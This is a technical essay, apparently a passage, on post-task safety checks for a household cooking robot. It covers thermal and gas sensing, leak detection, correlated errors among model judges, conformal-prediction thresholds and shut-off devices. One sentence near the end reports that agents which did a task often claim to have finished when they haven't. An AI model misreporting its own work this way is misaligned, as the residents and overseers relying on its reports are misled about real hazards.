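| Turn off a hot hair straightener | 9 | 3 |
| Pick the overheated battery from three on a conveyor belt | 8 | 3 |
| Pick up the warm cup | 9 | 4 |
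| Pick up an unplugged cable | 6 | 7 |

Without thermal images, the robot found the overheated battery about as often as it would by guessing. Heat didn't matter for the cable, and the researchers suspect that the robot lost depth cues when the thermal camera replaced the colour one. A household robot should carry both cameras. These success rates also measure perception and handling together, and they don't measure how often the robot would try to switch off a cold appliance.

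ThermoAct displays heat on a colour scale that covers only 20°C to 35°C, so a warm cup and a burning-hot hob probably look alike. A safety check should use the measured temperatures instead of the colours.

Son and Zhang (*Seeing the Invisible*, 2026) used thermal cameras to steer a four-legged robot away from heat. Their program reports a hazard on the left or right if the hottest point there is at least 30 degrees hotter than anything in the other parts of the view for at least half a second. The robot's minimum distance from a heat gun increased from 1.06 to 1.53 m, and from a room heater, from 0.79 to 1.54 m. This rule works for walking past something hot, but the program reports nothing if the hot object is straight ahead or if equally hot objects are on both sides.

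An end-of-task check needs a fixed temperature limit instead. *Chemist Eye* (2025), a monitoring system for laboratories, treats anything above 55°C as a possible fire or a precursor to one. The hob in the cooling example would exceed that limit for 31 minutes after every meal. The program therefore needs the hob's location and the time it was last on to avoid reporting normal cooling as a fire.

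### Why shiny metal looks cold

Thermal cameras measure radiation, not temperature itself. How much radiation a surface emits at a given temperature depends on its emissivity, which *Large Language Models and 3D Vision for Intelligent Robotic Perception and Autonomy* (2025) lists among the difficulties of thermal sensing, along with low resolution. Emissivity is close to 1 for a matt black surface but can be about 0.1 for polished steel, and the rest of the radiation that reaches the camera from the steel is reflected from the surroundings.

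If the camera assumes an emissivity of 1, its reading is approximately

T_reading = [ε × T⁴ + (1 − ε) × T_surroundings⁴]^(1/4)

where ε is the true emissivity and temperatures are in kelvin. Suppose the pasta robot's polished pot is at 100°C in a 20°C kitchen. With ε = 0.1, the camera reads about 31°C. An iron grate at the same temperature, with ε = 0.95, reads 97°C. The camera would therefore detect the hot grate but miss the pot.

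The camera can also read too high, showing 94°C for a cold pot that reflects a surface at 100°C. A second reading from another angle helps because a reflection, unlike a hot spot, moves across the metal as the camera moves.

A program can solve the formula for T only if it has the correct value of ε. If ε is set to 0.05 for the hot pot instead of 0.1, the program converts the 31°C reading to 148°C. Su and colleagues didn't correct their dataset for emissivity or reflections, so a model trained on it would learn from apparent temperatures. The simplest remedy is to put a patch of matt tape or paint on the pot, which the camera can measure properly.

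Measuring temperature by touch avoids the error that infrared cameras make with shiny metal. Son and colleagues describe an earlier system that estimates an object's temperature with an infrared camera and then measures it with sensors in the gripper. The camera would estimate 31°C for a shiny pot at 100°C, and the gripper would then close on it, so the fingers have to withstand more heat than the camera predicts. Glass causes another error because it blocks the infrared radiation that these cameras detect. A camera pointed at an oven window measures the temperature of the window, not of the food behind it.

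### Gas

To detect gas, a robot needs a chemical sensor, and the cheap ones are slow. Jin, Duranceau and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration-Free Gas Source Localization with Mobile Robots*, used a sensor whose heated metal-oxide surface changes its electrical resistance when it meets gas. Its time constant, the time it needs to cover 63% of a change, was 2.04 seconds in gas and 4.57 seconds on returning to clean air. At the robot's top speed of 0.27 m/s, it would cross a plume 30 cm wide in 1.1 seconds, and the reading would reach only

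1 − e^(−1.1/2.04) ≈ 42%

of its full value. The reading would then take more than a metre of driving to fade, so it could suggest gas where there is none. If the robot stands still for ten seconds, the reading reaches 99%.

Sensors of the same type also differ. The manufacturer allows their resistance in clean air to be anywhere from 100 to 1,500 kilohms. In the formula that Jin and colleagues used for ethanol, the concentration depends on this resistance to the power of 1.58. If a program assumed 100 kilohms for a sensor whose resistance was 1,500, its result would be wrong by a factor of 15^1.58, or about 72. Humidity, temperature and other gases also affect the reading, and a kitchen is warm and steamy just after pasta has been boiled.

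Jin and colleagues avoid calibration by replacing each reading with its rank:

rank of a reading = readings that are no higher ÷ all readings

Ranking a gas sensor's readings gives the highest one a rank of 1, whatever its voltage. In a wind tunnel, this method located the source with two different uncalibrated sensors, while the raw values did not. But the highest of many noisy readings in clean air also gets a rank of 1, so ranks can show where a known leak is but not whether there is one. To check for a leak, the pasta robot should take a reading beside the hob before it starts cooking and another from the same spot at the end, once the steam has cleared, and compare the two.

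*Mapping the Wind to Find the Source* (Jin, Wiedemann and colleagues, 2026) gives measured results for a whole search. The robot also carried a wind sensor and drove around a 10 by 4 m area with obstacles and fans. It mapped the airflow, predicted where gas from each possible source would drift, and favoured the sources whose predictions matched its readings.

Over 60 runs, the final estimate averaged 0.7 m from the source, after about 220 seconds and 37 m of driving. A version that didn't allow for gaps in the wind map finished in 166 seconds, but its average error was 2.5 m. An error of 0.7 m is small enough to tell a hob from a boiler across the room, but not one burner from the next.

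These runs don't show how often the robot would miss a leak or report a false one, since each had a steady source of ethanol vapour. The method also treats the room as two-dimensional. Natural gas rises and propane sinks, so a sensor at one height can miss either.

A check made immediately after cooking may miss a gas leak because the gas takes time to build up in the room. If 3 litres a minute escape into a 30 m³ kitchen, the average concentration rises by only 100 parts per million each minute. The concentration is much higher next to the burner, so the robot should hold the sensor there first, then sample the room a few minutes later. A badly burning flame produces carbon monoxide throughout the cooking, so an alarm that has sampled the air all evening gives better evidence of it than one short reading at the end.

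### Leaks behind panels

A leak behind a cabinet may be audible. Sound helped REFLECT identify events, and several microphones together can also show which direction a sound comes from. *OmniVLA* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses six microphones on a robot. If two microphones are 10 cm apart, a sound from 30 degrees off centre reaches one about 0.15 milliseconds before the other. For each possible direction, the program shifts the signals to cancel the delays expected from that direction, then adds them together. The sum is loudest for the true direction, and the program draws the results as a heat map over the camera's view.

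The robot used this map to find a ringing phone under a pile of clothes. It used radar, which passes through cardboard and cloth, to find the one closed box that had something inside. Across tasks with thermal, radar and sound sensors, it succeeded 84% of the time, compared with 56% with unprocessed sensor images and 25% with colour images alone. However, a slow leak is much quieter than a ringing phone, and radar can't pass through the metal often found in a cupboard under a sink.

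This design's filtering would also be unsuitable for a household check. A vision-language model picks out the objects relevant to the task, and the program displays sensor data only on those. If the task was to cook pasta, a hissing pipe under the sink would not appear, so an end-of-task check should use the whole heat map.

If the leak is silent, the robot can open the cupboard and touch the bottom panel. Two metal contacts on a fingertip could detect moisture, because wet wood conducts electricity better than dry wood. A thermal camera may show a cool patch where water evaporates, though a leak from a hot pipe would look warm. Early on, there may be too little water for either method to detect. A drip of 1.5 ml a minute leaves less than a teaspoon in the time the robot takes to tidy up, but more than two litres by the next evening.

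### What happened before the last picture

The robot can also destroy the evidence of a hazard before taking its final picture. In the apple-and-plate example from Lu and colleagues, the robot discovers the stains only after opening the cabinet that holds the plate. It can then act in either order.

| | Safe order | Unsafe order |
|---|---|---|
| First | Wipe the plate | Put the apple on the plate |
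| Then | Put the apple on the plate | Wipe the plate |
| Final picture | Apple on a clean plate | Apple on a clean plate |

A final check passes both orders, even if it reads the facts directly from the simulator. The benchmark catches the unsafe order by testing for stains just before the robot puts the apple down. In temporal logic, the rule "no apple on the plate until the plate is clean" becomes

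¬(apple on plate) U (plate clean)

A program needs the record of steps to test this rule. The record also helps identify what caused a hazard. Lu and colleagues point out that a final check that finds a fire can't show whether the robot left something flammable near the burner or failed to turn the burner off.

A program can carry the relevant history forward by adding a fact that wiping doesn't delete. Suppose the pasta robot cuts raw chicken for the sauce. The program marks the board and the knife as contaminated, and updates the mark whenever two things touch:

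contaminated after contact = either object was contaminated before

If the robot wipes a contaminated board with a cloth, the cloth becomes contaminated, and so does any bread the robot later cuts on the board. The contamination mark stays on the board until it is washed, and on food until it is thoroughly cooked. The final check can then report that the bread is contaminated, even though the bread and the board look clean.

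This cautious rule may soon mark much of the kitchen as contaminated, since it includes every cupboard handle that the gripper touches. It also misses contact that the robot didn't record. If a resident cut the chicken before the robot arrived, the log has no record of it, so the robot should wash the board before using it.

### What happens after the robot has stopped

A bowl of cooked pasta on the counter is harmless when the robot finishes. If bacteria in it double every 30 minutes, there are 16 times as many after two hours and about 4,000 times as many after six, but the bowl may look the same. A picture can show that the bowl is still on the counter, but the robot has to use its log to work out how long it has been there. If the household's rule is to refrigerate cooked food within two hours, the robot can schedule a return visit before then.

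A later visit can prevent harm only if it falls between the first detectable sign and the harm itself:

longest gap between visits = time of harm − time of first sign − time needed to act

Suppose a charging battery warms by 1°C a minute from 20°C and becomes dangerous at 80°C. It reaches the 55°C limit from *Chemist Eye* after 35 minutes and becomes dangerous 25 minutes later. If the robot needs five minutes to act, it has to check the temperature at least every 20 minutes. A failing battery can heat up faster and faster, which leaves less time to act, so a fixed temperature sensor beside the charger is safer than periodic checks by a robot.

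For slower hazards, one or two well-timed visits may be enough. The times below follow from the examples above and would differ between homes.

| What the robot left | When to return | What it should find |
|---|---|---|
| A gas burner it has just turned off | After 5 minutes | No rise in the gas reading |
| A glass hob it has just switched off | After 35 minutes | A surface below 55°C |
| Cooked pasta on the counter | Before two hours have passed | The pasta in the fridge |
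| A cupboard with a pipe that may drip | The next morning | A dry base |

A return visit needs a baseline, just as a comparison of pictures does, so the robot has to measure the gas and feel the cupboard base before it leaves.

### When the task has to change

Sometimes no check at the end is good enough, because the evidence has gone, the harm comes too quickly or the robot lacks the right sensor. The robot then has to work differently from the start.

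If a robot cuts bread on a board it has just used for raw meat, even a perfect record of its actions can only show that the bread should be thrown away. If it cuts the bread first, or uses a separate board, there is no contamination to detect afterwards. Similarly, the robot should not start charging a battery that nobody will be able to watch. If the resident wants the battery charged overnight, the robot should at least move any towel out from under it.

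A valve on a gas hob can leak even when the knob is at "off" and there is no flame. A robot without a gas sensor could boil the pasta on an electric ring instead, or ask the resident to shut off the gas supply when it has finished.

A hot glass hob in a home with a toddler is dangerous even if the robot detects it, because the robot can't cool the glass. But the robot can switch the hob off earlier. The manual on ManualsOnline suggests switching the plate off 5 to 10 minutes before the end of cooking, so that the remaining heat finishes the food. In the cooling example, switching it off ten minutes early would shorten the time the glass stays above 55°C after the meal from 31 minutes to about 21, or somewhat longer because the pot slows the cooling. The robot or an adult still has to keep the child away from the hob during that time.

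## Combining imperfect checks and deciding when the robot may leave

None of the checks described so far is reliable enough to be the only basis for letting the robot leave the kitchen. Several checks together can be more reliable, provided they don't all fail on the same occasions. The pasta burner example shows how much more reliable, using illustrative rates and costs.

### One check on 1,000 evenings

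Suppose the robot cooks on 1,000 evenings and leaves the burner on after 2% of them. Its check catches 80% of the lit burners and raises a false alarm on 5% of the evenings when the burner is off.

| | Burner lit | Burner off | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check raises an alarm | 16 | 49 | 65 |
| Check reports "safe" | 4 | 931 | 935 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The check misses 4 hazards, so 4 of its 935 "safe" results (about 0.43%) are wrong. Only 16 of its 65 alarms, about one in four, are real.

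Both figures depend on how often the robot leaves the burner on. If that happened on 20% of evenings, 5% of the same check's "safe" verdicts would be wrong and 80% of its alarms would be real. A benchmark in which half the runs are failures therefore can't show how far to trust an alarm in a home.

### A second check on the same burner

Suppose the robot adds a second check with the same rates and responds if either one raises an alarm. If their errors are independent, both miss a lit burner with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, and the number of missed hazards falls from 4 to 0.8. If the two checks always miss the same burners, the number stays at 4.

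Most pairs fall somewhere between. Let q be the miss rate of each check and ρ the correlation between their misses, which is 0 for independent errors and 1 for identical ones. Then

both miss = q² + ρ × q × (1 − q)

*Hidden Clones* (Bugaud, 2026) measured such correlations for 17 vision-language models answering ordinary questions about pictures. The average was 0.67 for two models from the same family and 0.53 for two from different families. Navasardyan and colleagues' results on recordings of robot attempts imply a lower correlation, about 0.23, between Gemini 3 Flash and Gemma-4-31B. Of the recordings that at least one of the two models misjudged, both misjudged 27%. Each model was wrong about a quarter of the time, so independent errors would have given 14%.

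| Correlation between the misses | Lit burners missed in 1,000 evenings |
|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 0.8 |
| 0.23 (the two models judging robot attempts) | 1.5 |
| 0.53 (different families, picture questions) | 2.5 |
| 0.67 (same family, picture questions) | 2.9 |
| 1 (identical) | 4.0 |

The three middle correlations include every kind of error, and none comes from a test on burners, so those rows show only the likely size of the effect.

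More votes don't solve the problem. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) gives a formula for the number of independent votes that N correlated ones are worth:

effective votes = N ÷ (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

With ρ = 0.3, eight attempts count as 2.6 independent votes, and no number of attempts can count as more than 3.3 (1 ÷ 0.3). In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine language models was worth 2.18 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent.

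### Two questions or two sensors

Asking one model two questions is close to the case in the bottom row of the table. In *Diversity Matters*, Tong, Hou and colleagues (2026) asked vision-language models the same question 16 times, with some randomness in how each answer was generated. When the models answered directly, most of the 16 answers were identical, and a majority vote often improved accuracy by less than 1%. When they reasoned step by step first, the average gain was 2% to 4%. Larger models gave less varied answers and gained less from voting.

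Neither rewording the question, as Oloo and colleagues' robot does, nor switching models removes the problem. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that shared errors remained across model families, prompt styles and training seeds. Better models may not help either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more strongly correlated between models that were individually more accurate.

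A camera and a power meter fail for different reasons. On an electric hob, a pot that hides the ring makes any answer based on the picture unreliable, but the ring still draws the same power. A pause in the ring's heating cycle can make the meter reading suggest that the ring is off, but it doesn't change the picture. Both checks can still fail together. At its lowest setting, a ring may glow too faintly for the camera to detect and spend most of its time in these pauses. A robot that has confused two rings will also look at the wrong one and check for the wrong change in power. For the pasta robot's gas burner, a thermal camera would have to replace the meter.

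### False alarms from many checks

Responding to any alarm catches more hazards but also adds false alarms. A second independent check on the burner raises the share of safe evenings with a false alarm from 5% to 9.75%, or from about 49 evenings to about 96. If the robot responded only when both checks raised an alarm, there would be about 2.5 false alarms, but it would miss 7.2 lit burners, more than it would miss with one check.

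The robot also has other fixtures to check. If it makes eight independent checks, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm on a safe evening is

1 − 0.95⁸ ≈ 34%

To keep the total false-alarm rate at 5%, each check could have a false-alarm rate of only about 0.64%. Stricter thresholds for raising an alarm would achieve that, but the checks would also miss more hazards.

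Correlation has the opposite effect here. If low evening sun causes all eight false alarms at once, they affect one evening instead of eight, and the share of evenings with a false alarm stays closer to 5%. A manufacturer therefore has to measure false alarms per evening as well as per check.

### Setting a threshold from examples

Many checks produce a score, and someone has to decide how high a score triggers an alarm. A score is calibrated if it matches the true frequency of hazards. For example, the burner should be lit in 90% of the pictures that score 0.9.

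Even a calibrated score can overstate the risk when hazards are rarer in homes than in the developer's recordings. If the burner was lit in half of those recordings, a score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1 that it is lit. In a home where the robot leaves the burner on 2% of evenings, the same picture gives odds of 9 × 2/98 ≈ 0.18, or a probability of about 16%.

Conformal prediction is a way to set the threshold without calibrated probabilities, because it uses only the order of the scores. The developer runs the check on n safe evenings that played no part in its training, sorts the scores, and chooses an acceptable false-alarm rate α:

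threshold = the k-th lowest score, where k = (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up

With 99 safe evenings and α = 5%, the threshold is the 95th lowest score. When the score of a new safe evening is ranked with the other 99, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places. It exceeds the threshold only if it ranks in the top five, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%.

*SAFE* (2025) uses a version of this method to detect robot runs that are going wrong. It reads the internal signals of a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements. A small network trained on successful and failed runs converts these signals into a failure score at every step. The threshold at each step is the average score of successful runs at that step plus a margin, chosen so that a new successful run stays below the threshold throughout with probability 1 − α.

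*SAFE* sets the alarm threshold using successful runs, so its guarantee limits false alarms but not missed failures. A detector that never raised an alarm would also meet the guarantee. The score predicts whether the task will fail, so there is no particular reason to expect an alarm when the pasta is in the bowl but the burner is still lit.

To limit misses, the developer needs examples of the hazard. *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) used unsafe situations to set the threshold, and needed only about 1/ε of them to keep the miss rate below ε. The lowest miss rate that N unsafe examples can guarantee is exactly 1/(N + 1), according to *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025).

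Guaranteeing a 2% miss rate for the burner would therefore take 49 examples of a lit burner. If the burner is left on one evening in 50, collecting them would take about 2,450 evenings. But the robot lights the burner every time it cooks, so it could collect them in 49 evenings by turning the flame down to its lowest setting and photographing it just before shutting it off. The threshold would then be the lowest of the 49 scores, and a single poor photograph could set it so low that the robot raised an alarm every night.

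### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee is an average, so a false-alarm rate of 5% could mean one false alarm every 20 evenings in each home, or one every evening in a twentieth of the homes. Luo, Zhao and colleagues make a similar point about warnings for drivers. Most drivers will never face more than one collision, so it hardly matters to them if missed warnings cluster, but a company with a large fleet could have several missed warnings at the same time. A robot manufacturer faces the same risk as the fleet company.

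A guarantee for one judgment also doesn't cover a choice among several. *SentryVLA* (2026) states this limit for its own method, which scores possible robot movements and then selects one. A household robot that keeps taking pictures until one looks safe has the same problem. If each picture has an independent 20% chance of missing a lit burner, the chance that at least one of five misses it is 67%.

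The most serious limit for a household robot is that the calibration examples and the new evening must be exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. A new home breaks this condition. If polished steel raises the scores of safe pictures, more than 5% of them will exceed the threshold. If a burner is smaller than those in the examples, its flame may score too low for the robot to detect. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) lists other causes of broken exchangeability, namely changes in surroundings or people's behaviour, worn parts and drifting sensors, and recommends refitting the threshold during long-term use.

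*SAFE* measured the effect by setting thresholds on familiar tasks and testing them on new ones. On three of five benchmarks, false alarms were more frequent than the guarantee would have allowed. On a real robot arm, no method tested had an AUROC above 0.64 on new tasks, compared with 0.50 for random guessing.

Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026), in *SAFECAST*, tried to prepare *SAFE* for such changes by rerunning the robot with added clutter, different backgrounds or reworded instructions, and using these runs for both training and calibration. On a real arm with one control model, this raised F1 from 0.41 to 0.54, but always answering "failure" would have scored 0.73. With another control model, F1 rose from 0.75 to 0.81, compared with 0.77 for that baseline. These are averages over nine threshold settings, so the best setting may do better. The researchers acknowledge that the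 extra runs don't restore the formal guarantee, and that a change unlike any they included could still degrade the detector.

*Foresight* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the robot's internal signals with those of a model that predicts how the scene should change after each action. On four long simulated household tasks, its balanced accuracy was 0.78, compared with 0.64 for the best earlier method. This figure is somewhat optimistic because it uses the value of α that worked best in cross-validation. The threshold varies within a run, but it comes from a fixed set of successful runs and doesn't adapt to a new home.

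Another approach groups the calibration examples by what the robot's camera sees. *Local Conformal Calibration of Dynamics Uncertainty from Semantic Images* (2026) does this for errors in predicting a robot's motion, and needs no examples from a new place if it looks similar to the places already used for calibration. A household robot could likewise keep separate thresholds for steel and glass hobs.

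The robot could also calibrate in the home. Nineteen safe evenings are enough for a false-alarm rate of 5% if the robot uses the highest score from those evenings as its threshold. A resident would have to confirm that the burner was off each evening, because the robot's own "safe" verdicts would include any evenings when it failed to notice that the burner was on.

### What to do after a verdict

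*SAFE* lists stopping, backtracking and asking for help as responses to a failure alarm. A robot that has finished cooking can leave, check again, switch the burner off again, stay nearby or call a resident. To compare these options, suppose we assign a loss of 1 unit to each minute of the robot's time, 20 to disturbing a resident, and an average of 2,000 to leaving a burner on. The last figure is an average because most burners left on do no damage before somebody finds them, but a few start a fire.

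Here, looking again means that the robot runs an independent check with the same rates, then calls the resident if the check raises an alarm and leaves if it doesn't. The values in the last two columns are the cost of the action plus the expected harm from a burner that stays lit.

| Action | Cost of the action | Lit burners it leaves | Total after "safe" | Total after an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
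| Leave | 0 | 100% | 8.6 | 492 |
| Look again | 1, plus 20 for any call | 20% | 3.8 | 104 |
| Switch off again | 1 | 10% | 1.9 | 50 |
| Stay nearby for an hour | 60 | 10% | 61 | 109 |
| Call a resident | 20 | 0% | 20 | 20 |

After an alarm, one reassuring look is not enough for the robot to leave. Before that look, there was a 25% chance that the burner was lit, and the look misses a fifth of lit burners, so too much risk remains. Of the single actions, calling gives the lowest total. The total falls further, to about 13, if the robot switches the burner off again, looks again and calls only if that look raises an alarm.

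The low penalty for a call assumes that somebody answers. If the resident answers only half the time, the total penalty after an alarm rises to about 266, so the robot should switch the burner off before calling. With eight checks, false alarms occur on one safe evening in three, and false alarms this frequent make the resident less likely to answer.

Staying nearby seems inefficient because it takes an hour of the robot's time to prevent a rare accident. It makes more sense when the robot already knows about a danger and only has to wait for it to pass, for example while a glass hob cools.

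### When to repeat an action instead of judging its result

After a "safe" verdict, switching the burner off again has a lower expected loss than leaving or looking again. With these numbers, it is better than leaving whenever the loss from a burner left on is more than about 260 units. The robot doesn't need to determine whether the burner is lit, because switching it off is suitable either way.

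This works only if doing the action twice has the same result as doing it once. Sending "off" to a connected hob meets this condition, as does gently pushing down a tap lever that is already down. Pressing a single on/off button does not, because a second press turns the appliance back on, so the robot must check whether the appliance is on before it touches the button.

A gas knob lies between these cases. It has a definite "off" position, but the robot may grip the wrong knob or damage the valve. If either mistake also counts as a loss of 2,000 units, turning the knob to "off" again after a "safe" verdict is worthwhile only if it goes wrong less than once in about 300 attempts. Few robots are likely to be that reliable in an unfamiliar kitchen, so taking a closer picture is the better choice.

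Repeating an action can also harm someone else. Sending the "off" command again can put out the flame under a resident's soup, closing a water valve again may interrupt a dishwasher, and pushing a cupboard door again could trap a child's fingers. After one failed repeat, the robot should call someone.

The robot should leave when no remaining action would reduce the expected harm enough to be worth taking. It has to add up the expected harm over everything it checked. If eight fixtures each had the burner's rates and every verdict was "safe", the chance that at least one was still hazardous would be about 3.4%. If the robot still cannot tell whether the gas is safe, it should stay in the kitchen or call someone, whatever the other checks show. The agent that did the cooking shouldn't decide when to leave, since such agents often claim to have finished when they haven't.

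### Automatic shut-off devices

A shut-off device acts without using the robot's camera, model or log. The details vary between products, but the common types work as follows.

| Device | What triggers it | What it does not prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Flame-failure device on a gas burner | The sensor beside the flame cools down | A burner that stays lit |
| Hob timer | A set time passes | A fire that starts before then |
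| Stove guard | High heat above the hob, or no movement in the kitchen | A low flame beside a towel, until the guard responds |
| Leak sensor with a shut-off valve | Water reaches the sensor | A puddle somewhere else |

The flame-failure device covers an open valve with no flame, which is especially hard for a camera to detect. It does nothing about a burner that is burning normally, so the pasta kitchen would also need a timer.

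Suppose the robot's check misses some lit burners, and a timer turns off 90% of those before they do any harm. Dangerous misses then fall from 4 to 0.4 per 1,000 evenings. Using another model from the same family as the second check, instead of the timer, would reduce them only to 2.9. The timer helps more because it still works when the flame is hidden or the model misreads the burner.

These devices can also raise false alarms, as when a timer switches off the hob during a long simmer. They protect only particular fixtures, so the stool in the walkway wouldn't trigger one, and neither would most spills. The robot can also interfere with them. A stove guard that responds to movement might register the robot as a person, and so fail to switch off the hob while the robot stays nearby to supervise it.

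### What a safety standard has to specify

ISO 13482, an international safety standard for personal care robots first published in 2014, covers mobile servant robots, the category closest to the pasta robot. It requires the manufacturer to assess the robot's hazards and reduce the risks. A burner left on is a foreseeable hazard of a robot that cooks, so it belongs in that assessment.

A general duty to reduce risk doesn't specify how often a robot may miss a burner left on, or what it must check before it leaves. To find any more specific requirements for the state of the home after a task, a manufacturer would have to check the edition in force and the rules for the appliances.

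A limit on misses would also need an agreed test. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) lists standardised evaluation among the open problems for robots controlled by vision-language-action models. Without a standard test, one manufacturer could report 0.8 missed burners in 1,000 evenings and another could report 4, only because the first tested its robot on bigger flames.
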